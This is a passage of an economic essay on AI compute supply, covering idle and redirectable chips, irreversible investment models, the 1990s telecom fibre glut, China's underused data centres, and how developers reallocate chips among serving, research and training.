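The surplus depends on how profitable the chips are. At $4.43 an hour the firm should buy 109 chips. Below about $3.40 an hour it should buy fewer than 100, because an unused chip then costs it more than half of what a working one earns. Slack of this kind should therefore grow when computing is scarce and rents are high, and shrink when they fall. (A glut of chips would lower rents, so to some extent it would correct itself.)

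Amazon's behaviour fits a version of the balancing argument in which a firm balances the inputs it expects to have in a few months. It contradicts the simplest version, in which a firm stops buying chips as soon as it runs out of power for them. AWS had already named power as its biggest constraint in mid-2025, according to Latitude Media, and Jassy expects its total power capacity to double by the end of 2027. The company is also trying to ease the bottleneck by preparing to build housing for construction workers in west Texas, where there aren't enough plumbers and electricians to finish its sites.

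Nvidia also has an interest in its customers having enough power, since a customer with warehouses full of unused chips may eventually stop ordering. The Information reported a deal in which Nvidia would in effect pay for more of the scarce input, investing $2 billion in the power developer Lancium to help secure several gigawatts of power rights for its customers' data centres.

But the emails would also fit a company that had bought too much by mistake. The team with no clear path for its racks is a warning sign, because insurance is only worth paying for if somebody expects the power to come. How long the racks wait would settle which explanation is right. If most of them are running within a quarter or two, Amazon has probably done something like the calculation above. If many are still in the warehouses after a year, almost no plausible rent would have justified buying them so early.

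Money may limit the practice before anyone finds out. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the 12 months to September 2026, measured by free cash flow (Singh 2026, in *Explained*). At an internal meeting that month, Felton jokingly congratulated the head of infrastructure on turning the whole company's cash flow negative, according to TecnoAndroid's *Amazon compra rack NVIDIA GB300 ma manca l’energia per accenderli*. At the rates in the emails, the early racks would come to $17 billion by the end of the year, only about 8% of Amazon's planned investment of $220 billion. They are one of the easier parts of that investment to postpone, at least where Amazon hasn't already promised to take them.

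## What happens when the money is already committed?

A firm that has paid for capacity, or signed a contract for it, can't get its money back just by deciding that it bought too much. Economists call an investment *irreversible* when the buyer can't resell it for anything near what it cost. An investment in buried fibre cable is almost completely irreversible, because nobody can use the cable in another city. An investment in a rack of chips is less so, because another firm may want to buy it.

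Firms balance inputs through new spending, so they can't remove a surplus they have already paid for. But they know this when they buy, which makes them more careful.

### Caution before buying, a hangover afterwards

Suppose that owning a chip costs 20 a year, and that good and bad years are equally likely. The first chip earns 120 in a good year and 60 in a bad year, and each additional chip earns 1 less than the one before. In a bad year, therefore, there is no paying work for more than 60 chips.

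A firm that can buy and resell chips freely will hold 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, because at those points the last chip earns exactly its cost. It holds 70 on average. A firm that has to choose in advance and can't resell will buy 80. The 80th chip earns 40 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, so on average it earns 20, which is the cost of a chip.

The second firm therefore has 20 fewer chips than it would like in a good year and 40 too many in a bad one. Of those 40, half sit idle and the other half do work that doesn't cover the cost of owning them. The firm holds fewer chips than its rival in good years but more on average.

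Irreversibility is better known for making firms cautious about investing. The main lesson of Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the standard book on the subject, is that a firm should demand a higher return before it makes an investment it can't undo, and a higher one still when the future is more uncertain. In *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, Abel and Eberly (1995) added the hangover effect, in which a firm that invested sensibly in good times is stuck with the capacity when demand falls.

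In their model, demand grows at an average rate μ with random swings of size σ. The firm can buy capacity at a fixed price but can never sell it. Its best policy is to buy only when the return on the last unit reaches a hurdle set above the ordinary interest cost. Its capacity therefore depends on the highest demand it has ever had, while the capacity of a firm that could resell would follow demand down as well as up. In the long run, the ratio of the first firm's expected capacity to the second's is C × H, where

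C = (1 − γ/α)^(−1/γ) and H = 1 + σ²/(2μ)

C is the effect of caution and H is the hangover. The parameter γ is the percentage by which the return on the last unit falls when capacity rises by 1%, and α is the negative solution of ½σ²α² + (μ − ½σ²)α − r = 0, where r is the interest rate. C is below 1 and H is between 1 and 2, so irreversibility can never double the average amount of capacity.

The first and last rows of the table are Abel and Eberly's own examples. The middle row uses the same formulas to isolate the effect of faster growth. The interest rate is 10% and γ is about 0.25 throughout.

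| Demand growth (μ) | Size of swings (σ) | Caution (C) | Hangover (H) | Capacity compared with a firm that can resell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 20% | 0.67 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 9% a year | 20% | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| 9% a year | 42% | 0.43 | 1.98 | 0.86 |

Greater uncertainty strengthens both effects, and either can be the larger. Dixit and Pindyck concluded that more uncertainty means less investment on average, but they measured the growth of the logarithm of capacity. Abel and Eberly show that the result can reverse for expected capacity itself. A new firm has no past purchases it might want to undo, so only caution affects it.

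Caution is most likely to dominate when demand grows fast, interest rates are low, production needs a lot of capital, and customers switch easily. AI developers clearly meet the first and third conditions and probably the last. For demand growing 2.6-fold a year, as the world's computing capacity recently has, H is only about 1.09 even with the large swings in the last row. (The full model can't handle growth that fast, because it needs growth to stay below the interest rate, but H doesn't depend on the interest rate.)

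That 9% is an average over good and bad times, and one piece of bad news can leave a firm with far more spare capacity. If demand halves, the firm has twice the capacity it would now choose. It needs about 28 years to grow back into that capacity if demand grows 2.5% a year, but only about nine months if demand grows 2.6-fold a year. Fast growth protects AI firms from long periods of excess capacity as long as it continues. The model also lets firms add capacity instantly, so it leaves out the errors that build up between order and delivery.

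### Paying for servers whether or not they run

A firm can be in the same position without owning any chips. Under a *take-or-pay* contract, a customer owes the agreed amount for each month or year even if it uses none of the capacity. Suppliers like these contracts because they often borrow to buy the chips, and their lenders want to know that somebody will pay.

Suppliers can impose these commitments most easily during a shortage. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, established suppliers now require customers to sign multi-year contracts and make larger down payments. Customers therefore tend to make their longest commitments when they are most worried about running short, which is also when their forecasts are most likely to be too high.

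Spread evenly over five years, Microsoft's $17.4 billion deal with Nebius comes to about $3.5 billion a year. If the terms are take-or-pay, Microsoft owes that amount once Nebius delivers the servers, whether or not it has work for them.

Suppose a start-up commits to 1,000 chips for three years at $2 an hour, or about $53 million. A year later it needs only 400. The other 600 still cost it $10.5 million a year, and it saves nothing by leaving them idle. It will sensibly use them for anything with some value, such as experiments it would never have rented chips to run, and the surplus then becomes redirectable capacity.

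Take-or-pay doesn't usually make a customer pay for a supplier's delay. The customer carries the risk that it won't need the servers, but a lack of power for them is the supplier's risk. The chief executive of the start-up Arcee told the paper that the company lost a deal for both money and computing capacity when a data centre ran late.

### American fibre in the late 1990s

Telecom companies provide the best-known example of committed money producing a surplus. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American carriers increased the fibre in their long-distance networks about fivefold. Over the same period, better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much. The network's potential capacity therefore grew roughly 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

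Without the better equipment, the extra fibre would have been close to the right amount, since fibre increased fivefold and demand fourfold. The equipment used dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many signals down one strand on different colours of light. A participant in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers, pointed out that a carrier no longer needed a separate pair of strands for every circuit. The new equipment could have carried the four years' growth 25 times over on the old fibre, so it replaced the new fibre that carriers were laying.

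This differs from the relationship between chips and training methods described earlier, where a better method makes an extra chip more valuable. An improvement creates a surplus when customers don't quickly find uses for everything it makes possible, and telephone and internet users in 2001 could not find uses for 500 times as much capacity.

The forecasts had also been badly wrong. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, traced the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months through the business press and a book by a former head of the American telecoms regulator, and found no hard data behind it. Traffic was doubling about once a year. Internet traffic was also only a small part of what the networks carried in 1997:

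| Traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |

The last column adds up to 399, which matches the fourfold growth in demand. If internet traffic had doubled every three months, total demand would have grown more than 6,500-fold, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small. Carriers who believed that forecast were balancing their inputs against traffic that didn't exist. Some carriers knew better, including Global Crossing, one of the largest builders. It assumed that traffic would grow 100% a year when much of the industry was talking of 1,000%, according to the engineers' discussion, but it still added to the surplus.

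Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001) attributes the telecom crash of 2000 to investors' discovery that capacity greatly exceeded traffic. According to Laser Focus World, a trade magazine, the research firm TeleGeography later estimated that only 10% of fibres carried any traffic, and that carriers had lit only 10% of the channels in those fibres. Together, these estimates imply that about 1% of potential capacity was in use. The figure was 1.3% for connections into Chicago and 1.8% for Europe. Other estimates, that 85% to 95% was unused, probably count only fibres that carried no traffic and leave out the empty channels in lit fibres.

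Much of this potential capacity was not yet usable, because a carrier had to install a transmitter for each channel it wanted to use. Carriers added transmitters one at a time as traffic grew, and the makers of new capacity-expanding equipment found few buyers after the crash. So the carriers balanced only the inputs they had not yet bought.

Traffic did not jump as the fibre became available. American internet traffic had doubled each year in the early 1990s, grew much faster briefly around 1995 and 1996, and returned to doubling each year from early 1997. It kept that pace through the years when carriers were adding capacity fastest. Now that fibre was plentiful, Odlyzko expected other constraints to limit traffic, such as the "last mile" between the network and its customers, and the work of setting up connections. The years after 2001 would be a better test, because cheap capacity came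 onto the market then. But if the network was fully used in 1997, demand doubling every year would have needed about seven more years to absorb the surplus.

Some analysts refused to call it a glut for that reason. *Too Much Fiber?* in Optics & Photonics News reported their view that traffic would double every year for the rest of the decade, so the unused capacity was room to grow. They agreed with Odlyzko about the growth rate. Their disagreement was about how long an owner could afford to wait, and many owners had borrowed too much to wait seven years.

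### China's unused data centres

Chinese companies and local governments began a similar rush in 2023. More than 500 new data-centre projects appeared between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Reuters (2025) reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. A government programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", encouraged construction in the west, where energy is cheap. Many builders assumed that public bodies and state-owned firms would rent whatever they put up.

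The data centres' builders misjudged both where to build and what customers would need. Many remote centres missed the government's target of a 20-millisecond delay, which matters for services that have to respond immediately. Demand for training also shrank after DeepSeek released models that were cheap to run and free to download. Sixth Tone reports that of 144 companies that had registered language models with the regulator in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training a year later. Most of the others adapted existing models, typically DeepSeek's. Better methods may have increased leading developers' demand for chips, as Epoch AI argued, but they gave weaker developers a reason to stop competing.

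By March 2025, Chinese news outlets were reporting that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reported that the market for renting AI chips had collapsed and that some centres were out of date before they opened. In July, four sources told Reuters that the centres were running at around 20% to 30% of capacity.

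These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), which disputes the 80% figure, lists five measures of utilisation that the industry uses: the share of racks that hold equipment, the share of equipment switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of that use advances a training run, and how much of it earns money. One centre in western China had filled under half of its racks and was using under 30% of its installed servers, so less than 15% of its rack space held servers in use.

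A year later, average utilisation had barely improved. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30% for more than 500 operating AI centres, from the research arm of the server maker Inspur. It also gives official figures for 2025, when centres offered 3.8 billion card-hours (one AI chip for one hour) and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%.

The unused 2.4 billion card-hours equal about 274,000 chips sitting idle all year. Even if they all matched an H100, that would be about 2% of the world's working stock at the end of 2025. But the official count can't cover all of China's AI chips, because it implies a total of about 430,000, while Huxiu puts Chinese demand for domestically made AI chips in 2026 alone at 4.2 million. The official percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much the big technology companies use their chips. Alibaba's chief executive says hardly a single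 card in its cloud servers is idle.

Private firms would probably have stopped building. Some local governments did, and Reuters counted over 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. But almost 400 more centres were planned or under construction in mid-2026. According to Huxiu, this is because local officials have to show their superiors money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power. A company cares about hours sold and the cost of each answer. The balancing argument doesn't describe an official who wants a high rack count, because extra racks are still valuable to him even if nobody uses them.

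The central government has tried to limit construction and sell the surplus. It banned local governments from small computing projects and planned to require new projects to have a signed buyer and a minimum level of use. It also wants a state-run cloud service to link the centres and sell their spare capacity, with standard connections nationwide by 2028. The industry ministry's plan set a 2026 date for common technical rules, according to CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025). Linking the centres under common rules is hard because they use chips from Nvidia, Huawei and others, and software written for one often won't run on another.

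Progress so far is modest. According to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the national platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can assign work to 110,000 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). That is about 7% of the 1.59 million petaflops of AI capacity China had at the end of 2025.

Meanwhile the better chips have become scarce. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes shortages of advanced capacity while low- and mid-range capacity is underused because of incompatible software and poor coordination. In November, a manager at a Shanghai network company made the same point in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* and gave further causes: training needs large clusters while answering users needs small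 ones, capacity that is scarce at peak hours is idle at night, and the places with cheap power have few customers.

In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, building by building, with ByteDance alone occupying about a fifth. They accept that vacancy is high, but call it lazy to assume that the data centres are simply empty, and attribute the vacancy partly to an industry that grew up serving many small tenants instead of a few giant ones. According to World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* (2026), Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that customers were moving into new buildings more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were hard to get. At least some of the vacant space is therefore now a surplus of buildings relative to chips.

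### Start-ups with servers to spare

In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who described AI start-ups that seemed to have committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for someone to take the excess. Brokers' impressions are weak evidence of how much capacity is for sale, and a start-up that is raising money has good reason to keep quiet about its unused servers.

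By contrast, start-ups that rent chips and resell them as a service for running AI models were finding it harder to get enough capacity, and some had begun buying their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. A broker can match firms that have spare capacity with firms that need it within days or weeks.

Subletting may even be profitable. Hindustan Times, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that the hourly cost of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year. If the start-up in the earlier example signed at $2 an hour and now sublets its 600 spare chips at $3.20, it makes $6.3 million a year on them. If rents instead fall to $1.50, it loses $2.6 million a year, much less than the $10.5 million it would lose by leaving them idle. In both cases subletting leaves it better off, provided its contract allows it.

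Start-ups that sublet while rents are rising have probably just misjudged their own needs. If many sublet while rents were falling, that would suggest demand was weakening across the industry, as it did for fibre in 2001. Public prices would help outsiders tell which is happening. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes several young companies that broker spare chips or publish rental prices, and plans by large exchanges to offer futures on those prices. Regulators have not yet approved the futures and are asking whether one firm's computing capacity is similar enough to another's to trade as a commodity.

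An active resale market also affects how much firms order in the first place. Abel and Eberly's companion paper, *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, allows a firm to sell its capital for less than it paid. Suppose a chip costs $50,000 new and $30,000 second-hand. A firm will buy another chip if it values it at more than $50,000, and sell one if it values it at less than $30,000. In between, it does neither, and keeps chips that it wouldn't buy today. A higher resale price narrows that range and lets the firm order less cautiously. So brokers reduce the surplus that firms are stuck with, but may also encourage them to order more.

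### Where a surplus ends up

Resale works best when the bad news affects only one firm. If every firm has overestimated demand, they are all selling, and none can get the price it could otherwise have counted on. China's rental market came close to this situation in 2025, and a telecom company in 2001 would have had to sell its fibre to competitors that had just as much.

Low prices can still draw surplus capacity into less valuable uses. A chip that is installed and has power is worth running as long as it earns more than its running costs, and electricity for even a large modern chip costs only about 16 cents an hour at the rates used earlier. There are plenty of customers at that price. A new centre in Zhengzhou reportedly gave local technology firms free vouchers for computing time, and Sixth Tone suggests cloud services and video games as further uses. So when installed chips stay idle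 for a year, incompatible software, slow connections or owners who don't try very hard to sell are likelier explanations than price. Fibre is different because even a free strand needs costly transmitters before it can carry anything.

The later value of a surplus depends on how fast it ages. Fibre ages slowly, and better transmitters can increase the capacity of a strand that has been in the ground for years. Magorian (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, judged that most long-distance fibre from the boom should still be usable more than 20 years later. But in the same exchange, Odlyzko (2023) had the impression that carriers left much of it unused because better fibre came on the market, and that they pulled the new cables through empty conduits left over from the boom. He asked for data to settle the matter. If he is right, the conduits deserve some of the credit that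 cheap boom-time fibre popularly gets for making the modern internet possible.

Chips age much faster. If a chip loses its value evenly over five or six years, one stored for two years loses 33% to 40% of its value before it is used. Idle chips also become a smaller share of a fast-growing total. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, their share falls from 10% to 1.5% in two years. Better methods let old chips do more, but they help new chips too. The recent rise in H100 rents shows that a shortage can halt the loss of value for a while, but a shortage also gives owners a strong reason to use their spare chips.

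The buildings and power connections last longer than the chips. A Chinese hall that stands empty in 2026 could later hold chips that nobody has designed yet, much as the old conduits took newer fibre. That would save its owner up to a year or two of construction, but the owner would still have to wait for the chips.

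## Can a jump come from capacity that was never idle?

A firm that balances its inputs has no reason to avoid capacity that is in use but could be redirected. Most of the world's AI chips are busy answering users, ranking advertisements or running experiments. If a developer could suddenly get much more out of these chips than their present users do, capability might jump even though none of the chips had been idle.

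Developers might get this extra capacity from a stock built for another purpose, or from chips that are busy with other work. They might also discover a method that works best with a different mix of inputs from the one they have.

### Gaming cards and web pages

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained an image-recognition network on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold to video game players. Training took five to six days. The network, now called AlexNet, won that year's ImageNet contest. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

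Gamers' money had paid for the factories that made those cards, so no AI developer had been balancing the number of cards against other inputs. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips per year, mostly for games. It adds that chip factories can easily switch to new designs.

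But researchers could not use most of that stock in 2012. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the Toronto researchers had to split their network between two of them, and nobody could have trained one network across thousands of cards in gamers' bedrooms. The contest also supplied only about 1.2 million labelled pictures. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) predicted that faster cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve its results. The plentiful gaming chips made the first step possible, but other inputs soon limited further progress.

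Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI figures showing that the compute used in the largest training runs then grew four- to fivefold a year. Over a decade, that compounds to between one million and ten million times. Faster chips explain little of this growth. Epoch AI has measured a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in chips since 2018, which would compound to only 29-fold over ten years. The rest came mainly from using more chips and running them for longer. Developers could buy so many more chips partly because a large industry already knew how to make them. So the gaming market probably contributed to AI mainly through factories and designs, and developers took more than ten years to draw on them.

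No comparable stock of data-centre chips exists today. Most data-centre chips are less than two years old, and nearly all belong to owners who bought them for AI and can see how much revenue the chips bring in.

Web text was an even larger accident. People wrote it for one another, and developers could copy it without taking it away from anyone. Llama 3-70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, fifty times as many as GPT-3 four years earlier. Paying people one cent a word to write that much text would have cost over $100 billion, and no firm would have commissioned it to keep up with its chips. Because the text already existed, developers could also correct the proportions quickly after Chinchilla.

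But a model gains much less from rereading the same text, so this stock can't produce the same jump twice. The data developers now need most, graded tasks and environments, costs money to make, so firms do have a reason to keep it in balance with their other inputs.

Ordinary software may be another accidental stock. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that AI systems have so far needed a purpose-built connector for each program, so there are many programs they can't use. He thinks GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, is now good enough at using a screen, keyboard and mouse to work with almost any program. He was promoting his own product, but if he is even partly right, a single improvement in a model lets it use decades' worth of software written for people. What AI can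 do would then grow much faster than the number of chips.

### Chips that somebody else is using

OpenAI set off the rush to buy AI chips, but it uses a small share of them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together had probably used less than half. In September Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five. The last column of the table shows each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, assuming installation takes one quarter.

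| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

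The five add up to 6.1 million, or 38%. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million were in operation and the share rises to 51%, so "less than half" depends on how quickly owners install their chips.

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remainder, but suggests that it includes compute used by smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Much of this capacity belongs to a few firms. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

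Google and Meta can therefore move chips to AI development without outbidding anybody. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 4 million were running, and DeepMind used less than half of them. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. In mid-2025, Meta used roughly half its compute for frontier AI and half for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, according to outside estimates. Later that year Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority, so it has probably already moved some of the compute it could.

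OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, so they have to persuade its owners to give them more. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's probably grew faster. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the total triples each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

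That growth can't continue for long, since it would take developers past 100% in under six years. So far, they have taken over other people's capacity mostly as a yearly addition to their growth, about a third more than they would get by keeping up with the industry. Once they run out of chips to take over, their growth will fall back to the rate at which factories supply new ones.

Some transfers are more abrupt. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and Anthropic could get it without waiting for new construction. But xAI is also one of the five developers, so the deal did not increase their combined capacity.

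### Chips that a developer already has

Developers have a reserve inside their own walls too. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on compute in 2024:

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

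The figures are rough, partly because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents also spread part of the research cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. For the largest run, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, each costing $1.50 to $3 an hour, running for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges give a total of $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion.

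Final runs also took a small share of research and development compute spending at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock-market filings to estimate the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI shifted to splitting its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development.

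The table gives shares of a year's spending, not shares of the machines available on a given day, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have made its largest run ten times as big by cancelling everything else. GPT-4.5's training probably ran from May to September 2024. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the start and end of the year, OpenAI had roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents midway through that period, and the run may have occupied between 20% and 50% of them. Developers also use experiments to decide which large run is worth doing, and without them might train a bigger model with worse methods.

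Astra's training run was larger, but OpenAI's fleet had grown much more. OpenAI said the run was its biggest yet and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman confirmed the number to Stratechery and said it was OpenAI's first run on so many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that the chips were Grace Blackwells in "NVLink72 racks", which hold 72 each. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says he almost certainly meant 100,000 chips, because the other reading of his wording, 100,000 racks, would be 7.2 million chips, and no known cluster is close to that size.

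If they were GB200s, each counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The run then used about 250,000 H100-equivalents:

- about 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025
- about 1.3% of all the AI chips sold by then
- about 0.6% of the 40 million or so that had probably been sold by the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI trained its most capable public model on roughly one chip in a hundred. Most of the others could not have been used for the same run, because this kind of training needs chips that are close together on a very fast network. Huang, whose company sells the chips, promised another 400,000 "coming online next" but gave no date.

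### A method that changes the best proportions

Suppose a firm has 100 chips and 100 units of web text, and each chip needs one unit of text to produce one unit of output. The firm also has 10 graded tasks, which it uses only for testing. It produces 100 units of output, and its chips and text are balanced.

A researcher then finds a method that lets a chip produce 3 units of output from one task and no text. The firm can move 10 chips to the new method that afternoon, raising output to 90 + 30 = 120. The day before, an extra task would have added nothing, and the firm needed all the text it had. Now an extra task adds 2 units of output, and extra text adds nothing. If the firm later gets 100 tasks, its output reaches 300 with the same 100 chips, none of which was ever idle.

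The shift from ever larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning, which OpenAI began with o1 in September 2024, was a change of this kind. Besides graded tasks, developers now needed chips that could quickly generate very large amounts of text, because o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

The new training stage seems to have used relatively little compute at first. For its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that the early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much training compute as the models they were built on. This is a very wide guess, but if it is right, a developer could expand the new stage by a factor of 3 to 100 before it used as much compute as the original training. The developer could do this in months by moving chips from other work, far faster than its total stock of chips could grow. After that, the new stage could grow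 only about as fast as the developer's supply of chips.

Reinforcement learning also means that more of the existing stock of chips can be redirected. Separate groups of machines can make the many attempts at each task, so the chips don't all have to share one fast network as they do in pre-training. Some of the 99 chips that could not have joined a giant pre-training run could help make these attempts.

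Reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training gets 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical top speed. For reinforcement learning they give 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. If all of a firm's chips were switched on, a check for idle chips would find no slack, but raising the figure from 5% to 20% would be equivalent to adding three chips for every one the firm owned. Input balancing gives the firm a reason to look for that improvement, but it doesn't predict when an engineer will find it.

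Even the measured size of the world's stock of AI chips depends on the method. Epoch AI has an index of how many users a chip could serve at once when running a model as an agent with 262,000 tokens of context. Memory matters more for this work than for ordinary arithmetic. On that index a GB300 is worth eight H200s, although its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, made up 50% of the world's peak computing speed but about 73% of its capacity for agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the work. Total capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak speed had grown 2.6-fold.

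A firm with many new chips therefore gained ground on a firm with many old ones when customers moved to agents, even if neither bought more chips. But the index describes what the hardware could do under ideal conditions. In a test with one real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI also expects slower gains, since Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, not 8.

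### What it costs to move a chip

An idle chip costs its owner nothing to use except electricity. A busy one has to stop doing something. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $1.8 billion on compute to serve its users, so each dollar of compute that it moved from serving to training would have cost it about two dollars of revenue. (Free users bring in less, so it would presumably start with them.)

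Customers also slow the movement of capacity from one use to another. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that OpenAI was pausing its "side quests" when it decided in March 2026 to close its video generator, Sora. The app was to close on 26 April, but the version that other companies had built into their products would stay open until 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The decision thus took six months to carry out in full. It may also have freed little capacity. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) gives a running cost of about $1 million a day. That is less than 1% of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for the year, though the true running cost may well be higher.

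Other companies control some of the compute that runs a developer's models, so the developer can't simply switch it to research. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own machines, and Epoch AI thinks this could take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet.

Outside the firm, rivals want the same chips. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A developer with a secret method might be able to rent a lot of chips before anyone else understood why. But secrets in this industry don't last, and Denain and Wu write that other firms can catch up through publications, rumours, training on a rival's outputs, or simply knowing that something is possible. Once several developers know that a method works, they all bid for more chips, which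 mostly raises the price.

These costs mean that fewer chips move, but some still do. Suppose a firm has 100 chips, which it can use for research or for serving customers. In each use, the first chip is worth about 120 a year, and each additional chip is worth 1 less than the one before. The firm puts 50 chips in each use, where the last chip is worth 70. If a chip costs 70 a year, 100 is the right number to own, and none is idle.

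Now a new method doubles the value of every research chip. With r chips in research, the last one is worth 2 × (120 − r), and the last one in serving is worth 120 − (100 − r). The firm gains by moving chips until the two are equal:

2 × (120 − r) = 20 + r, so r ≈ 73

The developer moves 23 chips from customers to research, which gives research 47% more compute within days. It doesn't move all 50 because each chip it takes is worth more to customers than the one before.

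| | Value of research | Value of serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 4,750 | 4,750 | 9,500 |
| New method, no chips moved | 9,500 | 4,750 | 14,250 |
| New method, 23 chips moved | 12,220 | 2,840 | 15,070 |

The move adds about 2,700 to research but costs 1,900 in lost service, so the firm as a whole gains only about 800. Someone who cared only about research would see output rise by a factor of 2.6, most of it from the method itself. (A halt to training would free research chips in the opposite direction, for serving customers.)

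The firm in this example balanced its inputs correctly. Its rule was to buy a chip only if the chip was worth at least the 70 it cost. It therefore kept no idle chips, which are worth nothing, but bought 50 to serve customers, and it could later redirect those. The more profitable uses people find for AI, the more chips a well-run firm will own that it could turn to something else. The firm's last chip is now worth 93 a year and still costs 70, so it will order more. Those will take about half a year to arrive, whereas the 23 chips were already plugged in.

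## What happens when a rule or a pause creates the constraint?

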